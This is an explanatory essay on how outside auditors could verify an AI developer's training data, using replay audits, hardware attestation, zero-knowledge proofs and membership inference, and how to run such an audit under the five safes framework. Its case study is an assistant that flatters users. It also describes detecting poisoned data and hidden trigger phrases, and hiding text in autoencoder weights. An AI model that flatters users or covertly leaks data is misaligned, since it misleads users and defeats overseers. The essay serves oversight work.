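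Auditors are much more likely to catch poisoned data if they focus on the blocks where data enters the model. If a company poisoned a tenth of the examples, recomputing 20 per cent of all blocks would catch it 36 per cent of the time, while recomputing only 10 per cent of the blocks where data enters would catch it 98 per cent of the time. However, the records take up a lot of storage. At the lowest rate that Jin and colleagues report for a model with 14 billion weights, 150,000 examples would need about 13 terabytes.

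AFTUNE's customer knows what the data should be, but an auditor has to learn that from the developer. An audit would have to use a root that the developer published before training in place of the customer's copy.

ReplayAudit needs no protected hardware because it lets the auditor see the checkpoints and data. If an auditor replays 10 steps out of 200, the chance of catching a cheat is 5 per cent for one bad step, 23 per cent for five and 41 per cent for ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing on steps with unusual statistics. For the same chance of picking a bad step, this cut the audit time by half or more for cheats that changed the learning rate, but increased it by 38 per cent for cheats that skipped updates. Xia and colleagues stress that passing the audit verifies only the checked steps, not the whole training history.

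### Trusting the chip

In principle, protected hardware could certify an entire training run. The chip would sign fingerprints of the training program and the finished weights, along with the dataset's root. If the program began from random weights and could read only the committed data, the signature would show that the model was trained on that data and nothing else.

An auditor who relied on hardware attestation would have to assume that the manufacturer has kept its signing keys safe and that the developer, which has physical possession of the chips, has not broken into them. The auditor would also have to assume that someone has checked that the program does what it should, and that the protection covers every processor in the cluster.

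Pour Demain's work with GLM-5.1 showed that protected hardware can run a very large model, but training is more demanding. Jin and colleagues found that training a fairly small image model entirely inside a protected processor took 31 times as long as normal. They add that large models don't fit in the protected memory and that support varies among the specialised chips used for training. AFTUNE avoids these limits by using protected hardware only for spot checks.

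*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative in which the developer sends its transcript to a data centre that both sides trust, and the centre reruns parts of the training. This reduces reliance on the developer's own machines, but both sides must trust the people who run the centre. Chips could also log signed fingerprints of the weights as training proceeds.

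### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, instead of a chip, to convince someone that a calculation on hidden data is correct without revealing the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the usual method. The developer commits to the data and weights, rewrites the training calculation as a huge set of equations, and then shows that it knows values that satisfy them all. The verifier uses random challenges instead of checking the equations one by one. To test a sum with a billion terms, the verifier sends about 30 challenges, each of which halves the problem, and a false total almost certainly leads to a contradiction.

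*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, a 2024 system in which the developer first proves that training on the committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that it is correct. For example, they could ask how often flattering answers won and get a count that the developer could not have faked. But ZKAudit was tested on a small image classifier, and proving one training step took over five minutes.

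Researchers have since produced proofs of training for language models, but only for a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report proving times of two to four minutes per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours to prove on one chip. That might be acceptable for a small post-training run, but it is far too slow for pretraining. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using such proofs to show which batches of data were used in the updates.

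*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public part of these proofs also reveals the training method, which is often a trade secret.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), the developer avoids this burden by instead proving how well a finished model predicts test passages. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the passages. Proving this for a 512-token passage takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes under half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up separately measured operations on artificial inputs.

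Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", zkLLMPoT establishes none of the three claims, because its proof does not use the training data. It could still help with the flattery audit by letting the developer prove, without revealing the weights, that its model assigns a higher probability to a flattering answer than to a plain one.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it can establish | Largest model tested | Cost |
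|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree | Existence | Works at any size | Hashing the files once |
| Choi and colleagues | Use, and completeness only against large additions | 1 billion weights (memorisation test only) | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any replay |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Use at each replayed step, and completeness if people replay them all | 1.61 billion | Slower training, and access to all the data |
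| Liu and Sharma | Use and completeness, by sampling | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| ReplayAudit | Use and completeness for the sampled fine-tuning steps | 7 billion | Training 13 to 50% slower, plus replay |
| AFTUNE | Use and completeness for the sampled fine-tuning blocks | 14 billion | Training 11 to 36% slower, plus 21 to 122 seconds per block |
| Proofs of light fine-tuning | Use and completeness for that stage, if the developer proves every step | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the training time |
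| ZKAudit | Use, plus proven answers about hidden data | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | None of the three | 13 billion | 131 seconds per passage |

None of the methods for proving that a model was trained on the data shown has been demonstrated on the full training of a leading commercial model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the two highest of their four assurance levels, including the one meant to withstand deception by the developer, were not yet feasible.

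### Does the model recognise the data?

An auditor can also use membership inference, a statistical check that needs no cryptography and no cooperation from the developer during training. If the model was trained on the files shown, it should predict them slightly better than similar text it has never seen. The memorisation test of Choi and colleagues makes this difference easier to detect by using checkpoints saved soon after the model saw the text. The difference is smaller if the auditor has only the finished model.

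Recent work gives little reason to trust such tests for single documents. *Gap-K%* (2026) notes that a model trains on most pretraining text only a few times, which leaves a weak signal. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), the signal shrinks as models and datasets grow, which makes commercial models harder to audit. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that repeated text makes it unclear what counts as training on a document. A document the developer never used may overlap heavily with others that it did use, while a lightly edited copy of a used document no longer counts as a match. Researchers also disagree about how to score the tests, and *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) calls for abandoning the usual measures.

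Pooling many documents makes a small difference easier to detect. Suppose a model predicts a document from its training data better than a matched unseen one 52 per cent of the time. For a single document, that is barely better than chance. Over 10,000 documents, the auditor would expect the training document to be predicted better in 5,200 cases instead of 5,000, a difference of four standard deviations. But matched documents are hard to find, and if one set is newer or more plainly written, that alone could produce the same gap. The seed that Choi and colleagues propose would solve this for future models, because it also selects a random part of the dataset to keep out of training, and an auditor can verify that selection later.

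Even a pooled test would miss the 1,200 relabelled pairs. Both answers in a pair are part of the training data whichever one won, so evidence that the model saw the text doesn't show how the pair was labelled. The auditor could instead compare copies of the model from before and after preference training. Training should have made each winning answer more probable relative to the losing one. If it instead raised the relative probability of flattering answers that the developer's file marks as losers, someone may have changed the file.

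Membership tests can't show that the files are complete, because an auditor can't test a document that the developer has hidden. Two checks may still reveal missing data. The auditor can multiply the number of training steps by the amount of text per step and compare the total with the amount of text in the files, although this relies on the developer's logs. The auditor can also prompt the model to reproduce text from memory and search the files for the output. If the model exactly reproduces a long, distinctive passage that isn't in the files, that would be strong evidence that something is missing. Finding no such passage would prove little, since the experts in *Kadrey v. Meta* could extract only short fragments of books that Meta did not deny using.

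## How would an audit run under the five safes?

The five safes is a framework for making five decisions together: what outsiders may ask, who gets access, where they work, how much detail they see and what they may publish. These decisions arise whether outsiders sit in a locked room, send in code or receive noisy counts. The framework began in 2003 at the UK's Office for National Statistics, where staff wanted to open a secure facility for academics and had to explain the plan to the board. Green and Ritchie (2023) write in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* that the original version covered projects, people, settings and outputs. The office added data a few years later, so that the framework could also describe files with identifying details removed.

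Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes* (2016), attach a question to each part. Adapted to the flattering assistant, the questions are:

| Control | General question | In the praise audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Who approves an inquiry into flattery? |
| Safe people | Can the data holder trust the users? | Who may enter, and what binds them? |
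| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Where do the model and the data meet? |
| Safe data | Could the data itself identify someone? | Which parts need masking? |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something confidential? | What may the auditor publish? |

"Safe" here is a matter of degree, and a data holder can relax one control if the others are strong enough. Green and Ritchie compare versions of the same dataset. Nobody controls who uses a version published openly on the internet, so the data holder has to anonymise it fully. A facility that trains its users, isolates its computers and checks every result needs to remove little more than names and other direct identifiers.

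### A house of cards

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) make the main critique of the framework in *Not fit for Purpose*. They argue that it sets no objective standard, so an organisation can declare its data safe without protecting anyone from identification. They also say it doesn't favour strong technical measures, such as cryptography or differential privacy, over weak ones, and encourages organisations to assess a risk once and never reassess it. They doubt that a strong control can make up for a weak one. A dishonest researcher can describe a harmful project as harmless and record the screen during remote access, so wrongly trusting a researcher undermines the other controls too.

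Green and Ritchie reply that the framework never treated safety as absolute and call that part of the critique a straw man. They argue that no common measure is possible. Calculations of identification risk look exact but depend on guesses about what an attacker knows and wants. They agree that controls affect one another, and give this as one reason not to trade them off by formula. They blame the organisation when the five questions become a box-ticking exercise.

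Ritchie created the framework, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the reply about measurement is convincing. The reply about box-ticking is weaker, because Green and Ritchie themselves sketch a careless plan that answers all five questions. A developer could therefore say that its audits follow the five safes while committing to almost nothing. An audit needs specific minimum controls in writing, and someone other than the developer to confirm them. Their paper also covers only public-sector research, where the data holder is seldom the one being examined.

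### Approving the question

Suppose the auditor wants to find out why the assistant flatters its users and whether the training data rewarded flattery. The auditor submits a two-page request that names the model, the datasets to examine first, the planned analyses and the kinds of results the auditor hopes to publish.

Desai and colleagues describe a range of checks on projects, from none to expert scrutiny. They also ask whether a data holder should allow research that might criticise it, and leave the answer open. For an audit the answer has to be yes, because criticism is a likely result, so the developer shouldn't decide alone whether to allow one.

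A joint panel could follow a model from health research. *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI in Sensitive Healthcare Data* (Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues) reports on workshops that Dementias Platform UK, a research data service, held with the public, researchers and data owners. It proposes a review in which a clinician, an AI expert, the data's owner and members of the public all have a say. The panel for the praise audit could consist of one person from the developer (with a vote but no veto), an independent AI researcher, a privacy specialist, a representative of authors and publishers, and a member of the public.

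The panel's main job is to weigh the purpose of the audit against the privacy of people in the data. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, suggest making this judgement before the other four, though they admit that many of the costs and benefits cannot be measured. Counting how often flattering answers won exposes almost nobody, so approval should be easy. Reading users' conversations about their illnesses to look for flattery would need a much better reason. The panel should approve the audit's question rather than a fixed list of files.

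### Who may enter

The panel admits three named auditors. Each declares any financial ties to the developer or its rivals, takes a short course on confidentiality and passes a test. Senior people take the test too, because Desai and colleagues found no hard evidence that job titles or long publication lists predict trustworthy behaviour.

The auditors agree by contract to take out only approved results, and not to work on a rival's training data for six months afterwards. Desai and colleagues knew of no national statistics office that had brought a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data. They report that researchers take the loss of access or funding much more seriously. The main penalty should therefore be a ban from audits at every participating developer.

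Desai and colleagues say that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and that most of the rest come from people ignoring rules they find inconvenient. Good tools and quick decisions therefore improve security. But an academic who studies official statistics has little to gain from a leak, whereas an auditor could sell a developer's data recipe to a competitor. Culnane and colleagues point out that people are more tempted to give in to curiosity, by looking up a neighbour for example, when nobody is likely to notice. Someone independent of the developer should review the search logs every week for names that have nothing to do with flattery.

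Desai and colleagues want data holders to behave well too, so the developer should promise to make available someone who knows how it collected the ratings, to answer written questions within five working days, and not to look at the auditors' search logs.

### Where the model and the data meet

Testing the "praise for the user" feature requires the model's weights, the sparse autoencoder and the data in one place. The rules of some British health research environments would prevent this. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* describes these environments as secure systems where approved researchers analyse records without names. Traditionally, researchers can take out only checked totals, tables, graphs and statistical models. UK LLC runs one of these environments, for data from long-running population studies. Its policy, last changed on 21 May 2026,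 bars researchers from bringing in pre-trained or partly trained models, model weights or related training materials, and from taking any AI model out.

Under this policy, the auditor could not load the assistant, so they could not measure its internal activity. They also could not bring in an autoencoder trained elsewhere. They could train a new model inside, but it would not be the model people use. Even counting flattering answers would be harder, because the auditor could not bring in a language model to recognise them.

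The policy makes sense for UK LLC, which calls it cautious and expects to relax it. A model from outside may contain data that nobody has permission to use there, and a model that leaves may carry details about the people in the studies. A developer, however, already holds both the data and a model that has learned from it, so running the two together in a sealed system reveals nothing it couldn't already find out. The new risks come from what the auditors see and what leaves the system.

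Other health environments are more flexible. *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from the University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre, lets researchers bring in a trained model if they can show that any data inside it is allowed to be there. Staff may let a model out after testing it, but don't guarantee release. A feature audit could work under those rules.

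The praise audit would best be run on a sealed group of machines in the developer's own data centre, with a neutral host, such as a university or an existing research environment, in charge of the accounts, the logs and the release of results. Moving the weights to the host's building would give thieves a second target. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list model theft first among seven security risks from outside access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report that Google supported. They also warn about stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended, so the auditors' accounts should expire when the audit ends.

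Before the auditors start, the host compares the files with any fingerprint that the developer published before training. The auditors can then run counts from their own offices and search the pretraining text by remote execution. They should read passages only in a supervised room, because a remote screen is easy to record.

### What to mask

Desai and colleagues recommend deciding on the level of detail last, because removing detail limits what researchers can learn, whereas the other controls mostly cost time and money. In this audit, masking could also distort the test. "Wonderful work, Maria" and "Wonderful work, [NAME]" are different inputs, and the feature may respond to them differently. Programs should therefore run on the original text, while people read a masked copy:

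| Part of the data | What the auditors can read | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to raters | Everything except staff names | They may show that the developer asked for warm answers |
| Preference pairs | Full wording, with codes for raters and placeholders for names and contact details | Auditors must judge tone, and see whether a few raters cast most of the flattering votes |
| Users' conversations | Short masked passages that the host has read first, with sensitive subjects left out | A few details can identify someone without a name |
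| Books, articles and licensed archives | A few sentences around each strong response | This is enough to judge a label but can't replace the work |
| Other pretraining text | Search results and counts, with short masked passages on request | Nobody needs to browse it |

The masked copy is still confidential. Culnane and colleagues describe a long record of supposedly anonymous datasets in which others later identified people.

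### What may leave

Output checkers can work by fixed rules or by principles. Desai and colleagues give an example of a typical fixed rule, which requires every table cell to cover at least ten people or firms. For research, they prefer the principles-based approach, which treats that number as only a starting point. A trained checker can release a smaller count or block a larger one, depending on the context.

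Suppose seven training documents contain a hidden trigger phrase. A rule against releasing counts below ten would suppress what may be the most important finding of the audit. A checker who reads the seven documents and sees that a contractor wrote them all as a test can release the count, whereas differential privacy would treat them like any other documents.

A large count can still reveal private information about a person. Suppose a table shows that one small firm's staff had 40 conversations in which the feature responded, and that all 40 were about losing their jobs. Anyone who knows that a colleague was among those users can then infer that the colleague talked about losing their job. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) calls this group disclosure.

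The six kinds of output below run from the lowest risk to the highest, judged by how much could escape and how hard it would be for a checker to notice:

| Output | Main danger | Control in the praise audit |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Small or uniform groups, and subtraction | Ten accounts as a starting point; comparison with earlier releases |
| Label | A name or phrase copied from an example | A person compares the label with the examples |
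| Paraphrase | Identifying facts that survive rewording | A second person tries to trace the original |
| Short excerpt | A search that leads to the author and the full text | Two checkers; no private conversations without consent |
| List of sources | Exposure of individuals, licences and the data recipe | Categories, plus large sites; the panel decides on others |
| Trained sparse autoencoder | Memorised or hidden text that nobody can see | It stays inside |

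The checkers should count accounts or authors rather than documents where they can, because one person may have written ten documents. The main result, that flattering answers won 3,200 of 4,000 comparisons, would easily pass their check, but a table for each rater might not. To stop anyone from subtracting one released count from another to learn about a few people, the host keeps a register of every released count and compares new requests with it. DARE UK defines this risk but didn't examine it, so the health recommendations offer little help. Adding random noise to the counts becomes worthwhile if many auditors query the same data. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) similarly argues that the wider circumstances of data sharing should guide the use of differential privacy.

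Hotchkiss and colleagues warn that explanations of a model can reveal its training data. For example, a labelling model might call a feature "thanks to Dr Okafor for biopsy results", having copied the name from a conversation. The checker could change this to "thanks to a named doctor for test results". The auditor should then score the new label and publish the score, so readers can see how much the change reduced its accuracy.

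Paraphrasing a passage can solve a copyright problem without solving a privacy problem. Desai and colleagues give the example of a study that mentions a respondent's dislike of living over the wig shop. Rewording this would still reveal where the person lives, so the writer has to change the facts. The new version might no longer represent the original, but the auditor can test this by running it through the model. If the feature's response drops from 8.8 to 3, the new version has lost whatever the feature responded to, but if it stays at 8.6, readers have some reason to trust the example.

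Quoting one distinctive sentence from a web page can lead a reader to the whole page and its author. This risk can grow over time, because a page that no search engine lists today may be listed next year. The auditor can avoid much of the problem by quoting passages from public datasets that activate the same feature, and using restricted text only to show where it differs from them. Model-written answers are the next best choice, if they don't repeat a user's details. The auditor should not quote private conversations unless the user agrees.

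*Sources.* A list of websites contains none of the protected text, but readers can use it to find that text. If the list names someone's personal blog next to a label about grief, it may identify both the writer and the passage. It can also help a rival copy the developer's choices. Hurel and colleagues describe how a contractor for Anthropic left public a folder containing guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning. The auditor can safely report categories, such as "customer-service transcripts". Naming the largest sites adds little risk, since the EU's disclosure form already covers the most relevant domains. If a newspaper asks whether its archive was included, the panel should decide, because the newspaper's interest in knowing conflicts with the developer's interest in secrecy.

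### Why the autoencoder should stay inside

A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, attached to a model that uses 4,096 numbers for each token, has about 134 million weights, which nobody can check by reading. A dishonest auditor could smuggle out 17 megabytes of text, or roughly 4 million tokens, by altering only the last binary digit of each weight, probably with little effect on how the autoencoder works. The host could destroy such a message by rounding the weights, but rounding wouldn't remove text that the autoencoder had memorised.

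Britain's health research environments have faced the same problem with medical models. DARE UK's recommendations came from GRAIMATTER, a 2022 project that drew on interviews with 20 research environments in Britain and abroad, none of which had mature methods for checking trained models. The project team identified three dangers: honest researchers who accidentally leave data in a model file, dishonest ones who hide it there, and outsiders who attack a model after its release. In one demonstration, an attacker who already knew a politician's age, smoking habit and two illnesses queried a model repeatedly and inferred that the politician was probably overweight with slightly high blood pressure.

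The team recommended that researchers and staff discuss these dangers before a project starts, and that staff attack each model before releasing it. HIC does this with full access to the model's parameters. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software that automates such attacks. DARE UK also wants staff to keep back some data that the researchers never see. Staff could then compare how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity on passages the autoencoder was trained on and on similar passages they had kept back. A clear gap would suggest that the autoencoder had memorised some of the text.

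These tests are a useful start, but passing them wouldn't show that an autoencoder is safe to publish. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) explains that some simpler models store training records in the model file, where staff can look for them. It also says that nobody has settled how close a reconstruction must be to count as a disclosure. The paper covers structured records and leaves out large language models. The GRAIMATTER team found no reported data breach from a trained model as of 2022, and thought this was because such models were still new.

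An outsider without the assistant's weights could do little with the autoencoder, because they would have no internal activity to feed into it. But weights can leak. Hurel and colleagues note that after Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network. If the assistant's weights leaked after the autoencoder was published, nobody could withdraw the autoencoder.

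Hotchkiss and colleagues suggest keeping a model inside the secure environment and letting approved people use it there, which is a better solution for most cases. They rate public release as high risk, or medium risk with technical protections, and secure hosting as low risk. Another auditor could then apply to test the praise feature and repeat the work. If outsiders need a copy, the auditor could train a separate autoencoder on public text. It would carry no restricted text from its own training, but it would still reveal something about the developer's model.

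### Who should run the checks?

A developer that ran the environment alone could block or delay unfavorable results, read the auditors' searches, and clean up the files before the auditors saw them. An honest developer could also miss problems, because the staff who designed the ratings may not see warm answers as flattery. Hurel and colleagues say that the pace of development and commercial pressure can leave well-intentioned developers with blind spots, though they don't measure how often this happens.

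The developer should still advise on each release of outputs, but not make the final decision. Culnane and colleagues point out that verifying outputs is very hard for anyone but the data's owner. A host may not recognise a phrase from a licensed archive, or realise that an ordinary-looking ratio reveals part of the data recipe.

A neutral host has no stake in whether the assistant flatters people, and may already have staff who know how to check outputs, though few of them will know much about language models. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) reports that staffing already limits the growth of research environments. A developer that hired and paid the host directly could replace a strict one, so developers should pay into a common fund instead.

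A regulator, unlike a host, can compel a reluctant developer to take part. But its legal powers may not cover flattery by AI models, and it may have to keep its findings confidential. It seems better suited to accrediting hosts and auditors than to running every audit. Britain has a precedent for such accreditation. According to Green and Ritchie, the Digital Economy Act 2017 set up accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs in research on government data, and put the UK Statistics Authority in charge.

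A joint panel would represent more of the people affected, but it would be too slow to check every table. It would also need expert help. In the Dementias Platform workshops, most data owners felt unequipped to assess AI projects and relied on the research environment's staff.

The most workable arrangement is for the host to check results and for the panel to approve questions and hear appeals. When the host proposes to release something, the developer has five working days to object, and any objection must identify the specific text, person or secret at risk. If they still disagree, the panel decides within ten working days. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to accept less control than they have now, since both can ask for redactions in evaluators' reports.

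Hotchkiss and colleagues conclude that researchers, data owners, research environments and funders should share responsibility for risks. Shared responsibility is too vague for an audit, because each party could blame the others if a private conversation leaked. The contract should make the host responsible for what it releases, the auditors for following the rules, and the developer for supplying true and complete files.

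The published report could then give the result of the 4,000 comparisons, the feature's label and its scores on public and restricted text, and perhaps ten examples. If the raters' instructions included a sentence asking for warmth, the report could quote it. To say that the ratings caused the flattery, the auditors would also have to retrain a copy of the model inside the sealed system, using altered ratings. The host would add a signed list of everything it had withheld, with reasons, so readers could tell whether that was a few private details or most of the evidence.
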